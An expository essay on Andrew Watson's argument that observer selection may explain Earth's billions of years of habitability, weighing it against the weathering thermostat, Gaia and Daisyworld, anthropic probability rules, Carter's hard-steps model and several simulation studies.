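# Andrew Watson's argument that observer selection may explain Earth's long habitability

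## The puzzle of Earth's long habitability

Earth has had liquid water on its surface, and life in that water, for three to four billion years. Scientists disagree about why. Most Earth scientists credit processes that push the climate back when it drifts. The Gaia hypothesis, which the English chemist and inventor James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the early 1970s, gives living things a central part in those processes. Andrew Watson, a British Earth scientist who worked with Lovelock on the idea, later emphasized luck. He argued that Earth may have stayed habitable by chance, and that a planet that lost its oceans early would have no observers.

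### Why a habitable Earth needs explaining

"Habitable" here means only that there is liquid water somewhere on the surface, and Earth's climate has come close to failing even that standard. Ice reached low latitudes during the two periods of "Snowball Earth" glaciation that Goldblatt (2017) lists in *Atmospheric Evolution*, though life survived both.

Stars like the Sun brighten as they age, and Earth now receives about 30% more solar heat than it did when it formed. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, explains that the early Earth would have frozen solid with today's atmosphere, while an atmosphere that kept the early Earth warm would make the oceans boil now. Yet Goldblatt points out that the oldest well-preserved rocks hold plenty of river and seabed sediment and few traces of glaciers. Geologists call this conflict the faint young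 Sun paradox.

Earth's neighbouring planets have not shared its long habitability. Venus averages more than 460 °C at the surface and Mars less than −50 °C. Mars seems to have had liquid water once, and if it did, a planet can lose habitability after gaining it.

Earth's habitability also depends on carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by trapping heat. The air, oceans, soils and living things hold little carbon compared with the amount that geological processes add and remove over time, so a carbon atom stays in them for only about 100,000 years. Tyrrell cites calculations from the 1990s in which a sustained 25% imbalance between supply and removal would freeze the oceans within a few million years if removal exceeded supply, or boil them away within a few tens of millions if supply exceeded removal. Earth has stayed habitable for roughly a hundred times as long as even the slower of these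 would take.

Three explanations are on offer: luck, regulation by rock and water alone, and regulation that involves life. For a long time hardly anyone defended luck, and a little mathematics shows why. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different timescales*, write an unregulated climate as a random walk:

dT/dt = a·η(t)

Here T is temperature, η is random noise and a sets the size of the jolts. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. A climate that typically wandered 2 °C in a million years would wander about 110 °C in three billion, far outside the range where water stays liquid. Regulation adds one term:

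dT/dt = −T/τ + a·η(t)

T is now the difference between the planet's temperature and a resting temperature, and the new term moves T back toward zero over a characteristic time τ. This is a negative feedback, a response that opposes a change. A positive feedback amplifies a change, as when spreading ice reflects more sunlight and so cools the planet further.

### The weathering thermostat

Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981) asked in *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* whether it was "simply chance" that carbon dioxide had declined at just the rate needed to offset the Sun's brightening. They proposed a mechanism that does not depend on life.

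Volcanoes and the heating of buried rock release carbon dioxide fast enough that, if nothing removed it, the carbon in the air and sea would double in about 400,000 years. Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and becomes slightly acidic, so it dissolves the silicate minerals that make up most of Earth's crust. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and magnesium to the ocean, where they combine with carbonate and settle as limestone and similar rock, which stores the carbon. In its simplest form, the whole process is CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂.

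If the planet cools, minerals dissolve more slowly, and less water runs over the rocks because colder air carries less of it from sea to land. Both changes slow the removal of carbon dioxide, while volcanoes keep emitting it at the same rate. The gas therefore accumulates and strengthens the greenhouse effect, which warms the planet until removal matches supply again. If the planet warms, the same process works in reverse.

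From laboratory work on dissolving feldspar, river measurements and climate models, Walker and colleagues derived a rule for the weathering rate W:

W/W₀ = (P/P₀)^0.3 × exp(ΔT/13.7)

P is the pressure of carbon dioxide, ΔT is the difference in degrees from today's mean temperature, and the zeros mark present values. On a planet 10 °C colder with today's carbon dioxide, weathering would run at about half its present rate. If the planet stayed that cold, carbon dioxide would have to rise roughly elevenfold before weathering removed it as fast as volcanoes supply it today.

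This thermostat is rather weak. In the 1981 calculation, it cuts temperature changes by about half, and with the Sun 25% dimmer the mean surface temperature is still about −8 °C. Walker and colleagues thought that other changes, such as in volcanic output or the area of exposed land, might have kept the early Earth warmer than they calculated.

The evidence gathered since then is mixed. Tyrrell notes field studies in which weathering depends strongly on the supply of fresh rock as well as on climate, and the weathering rate seems not to have fallen as the planet cooled over the past 66 million years. Arnscheidt and Rothman, however, looked for a stabilizing feedback in temperature records from seabed sediments and Antarctic ice, and found some support for one. In a random walk, fluctuations grow with the length of time over which they are measured. In these records, they stop growing on timescales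 between about 4,000 and 400,000 years, which fits the expected speed of the weathering feedback. Over longer spans they grow again, much as in a random walk, perhaps because mountain building and the evolution of plants keep changing the temperature at which the feedback stabilizes the climate. These results help considerably to explain why small carbon imbalances do not continue for millions of years. They do much less to explain three billion years without a fatal drift, and Arnscheidt and Rothman themselves allow chance a "non-negligible role".

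In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a lifeless Earth from core to atmosphere. After 4.5 billion simulated years, the model matched 19 measured properties of the pre-industrial planet, and they concluded that long-term habitability may not require life. But they did not test the model against conditions on the early Earth, when the dim Sun makes habitability hardest to explain.

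### The Gaia hypothesis

Lovelock came to the Gaia hypothesis through the search for life on Mars. While working for NASA in 1965, he proposed looking for life by analysing a planet's atmosphere. Methane and oxygen react and use each other up, and both remain in Earth's air because living things keep replacing them. In *Nature* in 2003, Lovelock recalled wondering what kept such an unstable mixture constant, and the climate tolerable, while the Sun brightened.

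Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, proposed that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began and has held it steady ever since, much as a body holds its temperature. They contrasted this with the possibility that conditions had stayed favourable "by blind chance". They also treated the gases of the air as having functions, and asked what methane was for.

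Biologists objected, most forcefully Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins. They argued that natural selection works on organisms, which compete and leave offspring, and that the biosphere does neither, so selection could not have shaped it into a regulator. Lovelock came to accept this argument, though he still thought that something keeps the Earth habitable. In *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia*, Lovelock (1989) admitted that the early wording "was sometimes poetic, rather than scientific". By 2003 he was describing organisms and their surroundings as one coupled system that regulates itself "at a habitable state for whatever is the current biota".

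The revision removes the suggestion of purpose. It also lowers the standard from conditions that are best for life to conditions that some life can tolerate. Almost any history in which scientists eventually evolve will meet this lower standard.

The revised theory also includes the weathering thermostat. Lovelock argued that chemistry alone is too slow to explain the observed weathering, and that organisms on the rocks and in the soil speed it up. Walker and colleagues had themselves noted that roots and decay raise carbon dioxide in soil to more than ten times its level in the air. So the dispute between lifeless and living regulation is partly about how well the thermostat would work on bare rock. Tyrrell is more critical of Gaia, arguing that it lacks a clear mechanism and conflicts with recent evidence.

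### Daisyworld

Lovelock devised Daisyworld in 1981 to show that regulation needs no foresight and can arise from ordinary competition. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) contains the mathematics. Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and its star slowly brightens. Its black daisies absorb 75% of the light that falls on them, its white daisies 25%, and bare ground 50%. Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing below 5 °C or above 40 °C.

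While the star is dim, black daisies have the advantage because they are warmer than the ground around them. As they spread, they darken and warm the planet. Once the star is bright, black daisies overheat and the cooler white ones take over, reflecting sunlight and cooling the planet.

The equations give a more surprising result. The area a that each kind covers changes as

da/dt = a(xβ − γ)

where x is the share of fertile ground still bare, β the growth rate at the daisies' own temperature and γ the death rate. When the areas stop changing, xβ equals γ for both kinds. They share x and γ, so they must also share β. But black daisies are always warmer than white, and the growth curve is a symmetrical hill with its peak at 22.5 °C. Two different temperatures give equal growth only if one lies as far above the peak as the other lies below it. With the heat transfer that Watson and Lovelock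 chose, the gap is 10 °C, so black daisies settle at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the star, as long as both survive. A brighter star shifts the mix towards white, and the planet's mean temperature actually falls a little. Eventually the star grows too hot even for white daisies, and regulation ends.

Watson and Lovelock then tried to break the model by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet. White daisies died out, but the black ones went on regulating the temperature by themselves. The model is stable because growth peaks at one temperature. Whether life warms or cools the planet, growth slows as the temperature moves away from that peak, which weakens life's effect. Biologists suggested that "cheats" would ruin this regulation by saving the resources needed to make pigment. Lovelock added neutral-coloured daisies with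 a 5% growth bonus, and they flourished only when the planet needed little regulation. Other critics said that real daisies would evolve to suit the new temperature instead of holding the old one. Lovelock replied that chemistry fixes the limits of growth. This is a fair answer at the extremes but a weaker one in between, since he himself mentions organisms living in hot springs at 100 °C and others at freezing point.

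Daisyworld shows that competition among organisms can regulate a planet, but it gives no reason to expect this on a real one. Watson and Lovelock warned that they were not modelling the Earth, and they assumed that all the organisms shared one optimum temperature and had enough influence to set the planet's temperature. Real organisms alter their surroundings mostly through by-products, and there is no obvious reason for these to be helpful. Oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis, and its great rise about 2.4 billion years ago coincided, on Goldblatt's account, with one of the low-latitude glaciations. The evolutionary biologist William Hamilton, who took Gaia seriously, said in 1999 that it would take "another Newton" to explain how Darwinian evolution leads to a habitable planet. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) still find critical pieces missing from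 Doolittle's own later attempt to give Gaia an evolutionary basis.

### Observer selection

The fifteenth-century houses still standing in an old town are the solid ones, because the flimsy ones fell down long ago. A visitor who sees only the survivors may overestimate how solidly people built at the time, which is an example of survivorship bias. Observer selection is the same bias applied to the observer's own world, because observers can only find themselves in places whose histories produced observers.

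The physicist Brandon Carter gave the idea its best-known name, the weak anthropic principle, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974). The principle is that we can only find ourselves at a place and time that allow observers to exist, and to that extent our position is "necessarily privileged". Carter later regretted the word "anthropic", since the principle would hold for any observers, human or not, and suggested "self-selection principle" instead. Watson calls it observer self-selection.

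Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, put the principle in terms of probability. Evidence favours one theory over another to the extent that the theory makes it more likely, after allowing for how we obtained the evidence. If a farmer suspects either mice or rats of eating his wheat, but his trap can hold only mice, he learns almost nothing from catching a mouse. Carter argued that, similarly, we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, so we cannot infer from life on Earth whether life is common or rare elsewhere.

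The same reasoning applies to long habitability. Even if planets keep their oceans only by rare good luck, observers will find themselves on the lucky ones, provided there are enough planets for some to succeed. Tyrrell estimates that our galaxy has billions of small, rocky planets in the habitable zones of their stars. This kind of reasoning is less familiar to Earth scientists than to cosmologists. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell recalls being "shot down" at a meeting for suggesting that chance might have been involved. Later models, including his, directly test luck against feedback as explanations.

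How much our existence should count as evidence is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two rival rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom (2002) develops in *Anthropic bias*, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also give more weight to a hypothesis the more observers in your situation it predicts. *Self-Indication Assumption*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses the example of a coin toss that creates one observer on heads and two on tails. Someone who knows only that they exist gives heads a probability of one half under SSA and one third under SIA.

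SSA and SIA can give very different results for planets. Suppose that on one theory strong feedbacks are common and one planet in ten stays habitable, while on another they are rare and one in a million does. Suppose also that planets that stay habitable are equally likely to produce observers on either theory, and that the universe is large enough to contain observers in both cases. Every observer's planet then has a long habitable past whichever theory is true, so SSA, with all observers as the reference class, leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. SIA multiplies the odds in favor of common feedbacks by 100,000.

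## Watson's argument, premise by premise

### Dawkins's dead planets

Richard Dawkins objected to the Gaia hypothesis in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He argued that natural selection could have made Earth regulate itself only if the universe were "full of dead planets" where regulation had failed, with a few successes like Earth among them. He found this improbable, and added that natural selection would also need reproduction, so the successful planets would have to seed new ones with copies of their life. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), Doolittle rejects much of this objection, which he once shared, but agrees that biospheres do not reproduce.

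Observer selection makes it much easier to accept that most planets that start with oceans might later boil dry or freeze permanently. Nobody would be on those planets to notice, so such a universe would look much like ours to its observers.

The fact that planets don't reproduce also stops being a problem. Natural selection needs offspring because it builds complicated traits by accumulating small improvements over generations. Observer selection doesn't build traits, and it leaves open how the surviving planets stayed habitable. Dawkins assumed they would be well regulated, but some might have been lucky.

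### The argument

Watson developed this idea in *Coevolution of the Earth's environment and life* (1999), in the 2004 chapter "Gaia and Observer Self-Selection", and in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008). In outline, the argument runs:

1. Observers take billions of years to evolve, and their planet has to stay habitable throughout.
2. Many planets start out habitable.
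3. Some of these may stay habitable by chance.
4. Observers can find themselves only on planets that stayed habitable.
5. So a long habitable record is only weak evidence of strong regulation.

The fourth step is the weak anthropic principle applied to planets, and it is hard to dispute. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to Gaia, cite all three of Watson's works for it in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018). They also report that roughly one star in five should have a planet in its habitable zone. This supports the claim that many planets start out habitable, although a planet in that zone may still lack water.

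Whether planets can stay habitable by chance depends on how far an unregulated climate would drift. If the temperature starts at 50 °C and changes at random, typically by 2 °C in a million years, a planet has about 1 chance in 300 of staying between 0 °C and 100 °C for three billion years. If it must stay within 30 °C of its starting temperature, the chance drops to about 1 in 11 million, which would still leave about 90 planets in every billion habitable by chance. A brightening star would lower the odds further by steadily raising the temperature.

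Watson, who had built Daisyworld with Lovelock, accepted in the 1999 paper that Earth has both stabilizing and destabilizing feedbacks. His conclusion is about what we can prove from the length of the record. "Chance" can include luck in a planet's feedbacks as well as aimless drift. For example, its organisms might happen to produce waste that steadies the climate.

### Why observers would need so much time

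Observers took about four billion years to appear on Earth, but one case cannot show that they always take so long. Watson's reason for expecting this comes from Carter's 1983 paper. Carter noted that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, yet nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the speed at which a star burns its fuel. If evolution usually produced observers in much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if the two times were about the same. Carter concluded that evolution usually needs far longer than a star lasts to produce observers. On this view, most planets run out of time, and observers appear only where evolution was unusually fast.

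Carter put the slowness down to one or two hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. The probability that such a step happens in any given million years is tiny and nearly constant. So if it does happen within the habitable window T, it is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. When n hard steps must follow one another, the probability of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within the window, the fraction that had already done so by time t is

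(t/T)ⁿ

The last step therefore falls on average at nT/(n+1), which leaves T/(n+1) before the window closes. For a window of five billion years, the averages are:

| Number of hard steps | Last step (billion years) | Time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the 2008 paper, Watson assumed that life began about four billion years ago and that complex life has about another billion years before the brightening Sun ends it. His best guess was four steps, and he thought there were fewer than ten. Carter had estimated fewer steps than Watson because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years, until the Sun leaves its stable phase.

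Four is a loose guess, because under this formula an appearance at four billion years is about 80% as likely with either two or eight steps as with four. The model still supports Watson's first premise. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for half the window has 1/16 the chance of producing observers that it would have if it stayed habitable throughout, and one that lasts a fifth of the window has 1/625 the chance. Observers should therefore be much more common on planets that stay habitable than on those that become uninhabitable early.

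The model also predicts that past steps should be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, even if some were much harder than others. A step with an expected wait of 20 billion years and one with an expected wait of 20 trillion take about the same time on average in the rare histories where both occur. Watson compared this prediction with the major transitions in evolution, a list that biologists had drawn up for other purposes. According to the magazine *Nautilus*, he found seven candidates, including the genetic code and the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes. He also compared it with large reorganizations of Earth's chemical cycles, such as those at the start and end of the Proterozoic, the eon from about 2.5 billion to 540 million years ago. He thought the fit was good enough to support the "Rare Earth" hypothesis, the idea that microbes may be common in the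 universe but complex life is much rarer and intelligence rarer still.

### A challenge to the hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues grant that this spacing fits the model, but they dispute the assumption that a step is improbable because it seems to have happened only once.

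A step that happened several times can look unique if only one of the lineages survived. Plants and most algae inherited their photosynthetic organelles from a single merger of cells more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought it was the only one of its kind. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic organelles in a separate merger only about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second merger.

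An easy step may also happen only once because the first lineage to take it hinders the others. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability. Oxygen then destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues also object to Watson's use of the major transitions. Biologists now use that list for cases in which organisms join to form a larger individual, and many of these, such as the colonial Portuguese man o' war, are not part of human ancestry.

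If the steps were easy, something else must have delayed humans. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans could not appear until the environment was suitable, and above all until there was enough oxygen. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88%. The air seems to have reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason for so long a delay, and oxygen is a good one. But if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, there were still hard steps, in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model.

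The origin of life is the most disputed candidate, because traces of it appear within about 700 million years of the first oceans. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats Carter's warning that, if there were hard steps, this early date is "a selection effect, not a rate measurement". Observers who need billions of years of further evolution could not exist if life had started late. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) accounts for this effect but still favours a fast origin. When life appears early enough, the odds for a fast origin over a slow one are at least T/2t, where T is the lifespan of the biosphere and t is the delay before the first evidence of life. For a lifespan of 5.4 billion years and a delay of 700 million, this minimum is about 4 to 1. Evidence of life within 200 million years would raise it to about 13 to 1. Brewer,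 Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use a different method to conclude that the early start does not rule out life being rare.

Watson's first premise does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Even if oxygen determined how long observers took to evolve, they would still need a planet that stays habitable for billions of years. The premise would be in doubt if oxygen could build up much faster on other planets, a possibility Mills and colleagues leave open. Observers could then appear on young planets, so they would not necessarily see a long record of habitability.

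### Lucky planets and regulated planets

The conclusion that a long record of habitability is weak evidence of regulation needs more care than the premises do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planet with strong regulation has a 0.9 probability of staying habitable long enough for observers to evolve, and that a planet without it has a 0.0001 probability.

If 1 in 1,000 of a million planets has strong regulation, about 900 of those 1,000 survive, along with about 100 of the 999,000 others. So about 90% of the survivors are regulated, even though regulation is rare to begin with. If only one planet in the million is regulated, about 100 planets survive by luck, compared with an expected 0.9 regulated ones, and the regulated share of survivors is under 1%. The two kinds are equally common among survivors when about 1 planet in 9,000 starts out regulated.

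So observer selection does not show that Earth lacks regulation. It may even make regulation more likely here than on a typical planet, because regulated planets survive more often. Lenton and colleagues similarly suggest that complex, self-aware life probably needs stabilizing feedbacks of a certain number or strength. But given observer selection, we can't conclude that Earth must be regulated just because it lasted. That conclusion follows only if regulation is not too rare among planets, and nobody knows how rare it is.

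Feedbacks that regulate the climate leave traces in climate records, so they can be studied without asking how long Earth has stayed habitable. The steadiness of the climate may also matter, since selection can explain only as much steadiness as observers need. David Waltham, a British geophysicist who applies observer selection to Earth's climate, is struck by how little tropical sea temperatures have varied over roughly the last 540 million years. He puts the variation at about 1%, which is about 3 °C if he is measuring from absolute zero. If intelligent animals could have evolved through much wider swings, regulation explains this steadiness better than luck does. If they could not, every observer would see a similarly steady climate. Biologists do not know how much variation would have prevented such animals from evolving.

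### Does life usually regulate its planet?

The Gaia hypothesis is usually meant to apply to life in general as well as to Earth, so we can compare two broader hypotheses. In the first, life nearly always regulates its planet, and 90% of planets with life stay habitable. In the second, life almost never regulates its planet, and 0.01% of planets with life stay habitable. How much should Earth's long record of habitability favour the first hypothesis?

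If the universe contained only one planet with life, the answer would be a great deal. Observers would be 9,000 times as likely to exist at all if life regulates. But as the number of planets grows, lucky survivors become almost certain. With N planets, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

which is 63% for 10,000 planets and more than 99.99% for 100,000. If most survivors never produce observers, because of hard steps for instance, the universe must be larger still. This is why Watson's argument needs a great many planets.

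If the universe is large enough to contain observers under either hypothesis, the answer again depends on whether one uses SSA or SIA. Under SSA, with all observers as the reference class, the factor is about 1. Under SIA, regulation gains a factor of 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore reject Watson's conclusion as applied to life in general, even if they accept all four premises.

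Many philosophers regard it as a fault in SIA that merely existing provides so much support. Under the rule, someone can become almost certain that the universe is crowded without any astronomical evidence, which is known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. The difficulty with SSA is that its result depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose the class also includes microbes, which live on planets that later become uninhabitable as well as on those that stay habitable. Observers on long-lived planets then make up a larger share of the class if life usually regulates, so our being among them is evidence for regulation. The factor could be anywhere between 1 and 9,000, depending on how heavily the microbes outnumber the observers.

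Brewer and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from the reference class. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the rule no longer favours crowded universes as such. With observers as the class, it again gives a factor of about 1 here. They argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. But a class of observers only may not be large enough in this case, because it leaves out everything that lived on the planets that failed.

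Watson's own model of evolution complicates the argument further. The factor of 1 under SSA assumes that observers could not have appeared much earlier than we did. But if observers can appear as soon as four hard steps are complete, and unregulated planets fail at a steady rate that leaves only 0.0001 of them after four billion years, then most observers on unregulated planets would be early ones. They would appear after about 1.7 billion years on average, because few of their planets last much longer. An appearance at four billion years, like ours, would be about 14 times as likely if life usually regulates, so even under SSA our lateness would be fairly good evidence for regulation. Mills and colleagues, who are critics of the hard steps, suggest that slow-rising oxygen kept observers from appearing any sooner. If so, the factor returns to about 1, and Watson's conclusion is better supported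 than it is under the hard steps.

Other planets could provide evidence that does not depend on any of these rules. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) reports the complaint that anthropic reasoning is unfalsifiable and calls such arguments "clearly inadequate" for guiding the search for life. This is a fair criticism of the bare principle that observers must live on habitable planets, which fits any history that Earth could have had. But astronomers can hope to learn how often planets with life stay habitable, because we can observe planets we do not live on. Lenton and colleagues suggest looking at the ages of inhabited planets. If life tends to stabilize its surroundings, inhabited planets should be older on average than they would be if life had no effect, and they should be younger if life tends to destabilize its surroundings. They say the hard part is working out what ages to expect if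 life had no effect.

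## Replies from Gaia's defenders and tests by simulation

Gaia's defenders, like many other Earth scientists, reply that three billion years is too long for luck. Tyrrell reports the argument that a random walk would have had an "impossibly small likelihood" of staying habitable. This would refute Watson only if the likelihood were so small that, even among all the planets that exist, none would be expected to stay habitable by luck.

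### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

Tyrrell tested luck against feedback by simulating planets with a single equation:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

T is the surface temperature and t is time. The term f(T) is the combined rate at which the planet's feedbacks warm or cool it at a given temperature, and φ sets a slow trend, such as the brightening of a star. Tyrrell counted −10 °C to 60 °C as habitable. For each planet he picked between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures in that range, gave each a random rate of warming or cooling, and joined the points with straight lines. Some planets had wide zones of negative feedback, while others had mostly zones where the temperature runs away.

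Each run began at a random temperature, and random jolts then represented events such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Runs averaged about 12,000 jolts of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C and two or three of around 32 °C. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed in the habitable range for three billion years.

Tyrrell first ran a few planets 1,000 times each. One that always pushed the temperature towards the middle of the range succeeded every time, and one with no feedbacks failed every time. The failures support Gaia's defenders, but 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish a chance of one in a million from no chance, and one in a million would be more than enough for Watson's argument. With the fewest jolts that Tyrrell's settings allow, a rough calculation gives a planet without feedbacks about 1 chance in 3 billion, so a galaxy with billions of suitable planets might contain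 one or two successes. With the average number of jolts, the chance falls below 1 in 10³⁰, too low to expect a success anywhere in the observable universe. If the settings are realistic, random drift could explain only planets that had unusually few jolts.

In the main simulation, Tyrrell ran 100,000 planets with random feedbacks 100 times each. About 1.45% of the ten million runs succeeded. If feedbacks made no difference, nearly all the successes would have been spread thinly, with one or two per planet. If only feedbacks mattered, about 1,450 planets would have succeeded every time and the rest never. The simulation produced 8,710 planets that succeeded at least once, only one of which succeeded every time.

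Earth has had only one run, so it is best compared with simulated planets that stayed habitable on their first. These planets had a 39% chance of staying habitable on a second run, about 27 times the average for all planets. They were therefore much better regulated than typical planets, but most would have failed in a rerun with different luck.

How to interpret the 39% depends on what counts as chance. Tyrrell counts the jolts and the starting temperature as chance but a planet's feedbacks as mechanism, even though he drew those at random too. If having good feedbacks is also luck, then luck played a much larger part than the figure suggests. But some of the failures had nothing to do with later disasters. One of Tyrrell's example planets happened to start in a zone of runaway cooling and failed immediately. A second Earth that started at the same temperature as the first might therefore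 do better than 39%.

Tyrrell also tried 37 variants of the model, changing, for example, the strength of the feedbacks, the number of jolts and the time that intelligence takes to evolve. In all of them the outcome fell between pure luck and pure mechanism, although the overall success rate varied greatly.

The model includes only temperature. Its standard version also assumes that feedbacks are as likely to destabilize a planet as to stabilize it, which Tyrrell admits could be wrong. Hotter planets radiate more heat, which favours stability, but ice and water vapour amplify temperature changes. He could not take typical feedback strengths from Earth, because observer selection makes Earth a biased sample. And since f(T) combines biological and non-biological feedbacks, the simulation can't be used to test whether life helps keep planets habitable.

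Waltham, who argues for luck, was reserved about the result when he spoke to the Earth science magazine Eos in 2021. He pointed out that the model has both luck and stability built in and then shows that neither alone fits the results. He granted that this "may seem like circular reasoning", but said that Daisyworld has the same problem and that both models show their ideas can work in principle. His assessment seems about right, since an in-between result was nearly inevitable and the exact balance depends on settings that nobody can yet check.

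### Sequential selection through a snowball Earth

Other defenders accept observer selection but argue that regulation tends to arise anyway. Lenton and colleagues propose that a single planet can acquire stabilizing feedbacks, without competing against other planets, through a process they call sequential selection. Ordinary natural selection can improve conditions that organisms keep partly to themselves, but carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so an organism that improves the air helps its rivals as much as itself.

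The idea goes back to a machine that the British cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby built in the 1940s from four wartime bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of its four variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement.

On a planet, evolution does the rewiring. Suppose a new kind of microbe appears whose waste cools the climate. If the planet is too warm for the microbe, cooling helps it grow, which cools the planet further. Once the temperature falls below the microbe's optimum, more cooling slows its growth, so the feedback becomes negative and the climate settles.

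If the planet was already cool, the same microbe does harm. Its numbers might fall quickly enough to limit the damage. But if they fall too slowly, or if spreading ice starts to reflect away sunlight, the planet may freeze almost completely, leaving life only in small refuges such as hot springs. In Lenton and colleagues' account, this freeze removes whatever caused it, along with much else. After the thaw, the survivors spread and evolve, and a new trial begins. Unstable arrangements soon end in another crisis, while a stable one lasts until a new organism or an outside shock upsets it.

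Lenton and colleagues say that this process finds arrangements that are good enough but can't refine them the way natural selection refines an eye. The process can also fail. In Greenhouse World, one of the simulations they describe, randomly assembled communities typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before a disruption killed everything, which implies a risk of very roughly 3% to 9% per disruption.

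Sequential selection still depends on luck, because life has to survive every crisis. It reduces the luck Earth needed, and it is compatible with Watson's argument.

### Selection by survival

Doolittle proposes an even simpler mechanism, selection by survival. If some biospheres have traits that help them last, they make up a growing share of the survivors, even though biospheres don't reproduce. A biosphere that lasts longer also has more time to acquire more such traits by chance.

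In *Alternative Mechanisms for Gaia*, Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) compared this with pure chance by simulating 10,000 isolated biospheres under each of three sets of rules. Under the first, every biosphere had the same fixed risk of extinction. Under the second, microbes changed the temperature through their waste, and the risk rose as the temperature moved away from an ideal value, but temperature did not affect the microbes' growth. Under the third, temperature also affected their growth, which completed the feedback loop.

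Which rules worked best depended on the starting temperature. When it was far from the ideal, random changes had a good chance of helping, and biospheres that altered their climate without feedback lasted longer than those with a fixed risk. When it was near the ideal, most changes made things worse, and biospheres with a fixed risk did better. Feedback prevented the worst damage, because microbes that spoiled their climate stopped growing, but microbes that were too sensitive to a poor starting climate starved almost at once. Even close to the ideal, biospheres with feedback generally did worse than those that had no effect on their climate. This result, from a team that includes Lenton, is useful because it means that feedback between life and climate doesn't automatically do better than luck.

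### Games with dice

Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, simplify these ideas into dice games. Each roll stands for a stable period in a planet's history, and the number rolled is the period's length. With ten-sided dice, the average roll is 5.5.

For selection by survival, roll a great many dice once each and remove every die when its time is up. With M-sided dice, the average number showing among those left at step t is

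(M + t)/2

With ten sides, this reaches 7.5 at step 5 and 10 at step 10. The average has nearly doubled, but no die has changed.

For sequential selection, roll one die again and again and look at it at a random moment. A ten stays on the table ten times as long as a one, so you are more likely to catch a high number. The average is

(2M + 1)/3

or 7 with ten sides. The later rolls are no better than the early ones, and only the timing of the look makes the die seem good. If every snowball Earth wiped the slate clean, sequential selection would produce just this kind of illusion, and the defenders' mechanism would add little to Watson's point.

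The outcome changes if the game has a memory. In one version, the die starts with a single side and gains another each time it shows its highest number. The average now really improves, to

(2∛(6t) + 1)/3

which is about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 121 after a million. Progress slows down because a die with more sides takes longer to show its highest number, and each roll also tends to last longer.

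A lot therefore depends on how much diversity survives a crisis. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest three ways it could survive. Microbes can lie dormant, often for decades and perhaps for millions of years. Species can retreat to refuges and spread again later. Microbes also swap genes, so a useful gene can outlive the species in which it arose. In simulations where ecosystems restarted after each total collapse, those with more species to draw on ended up larger and stabilized sooner. When Arthur and Nicholson let new species evolve, upheavals became rarer over time.

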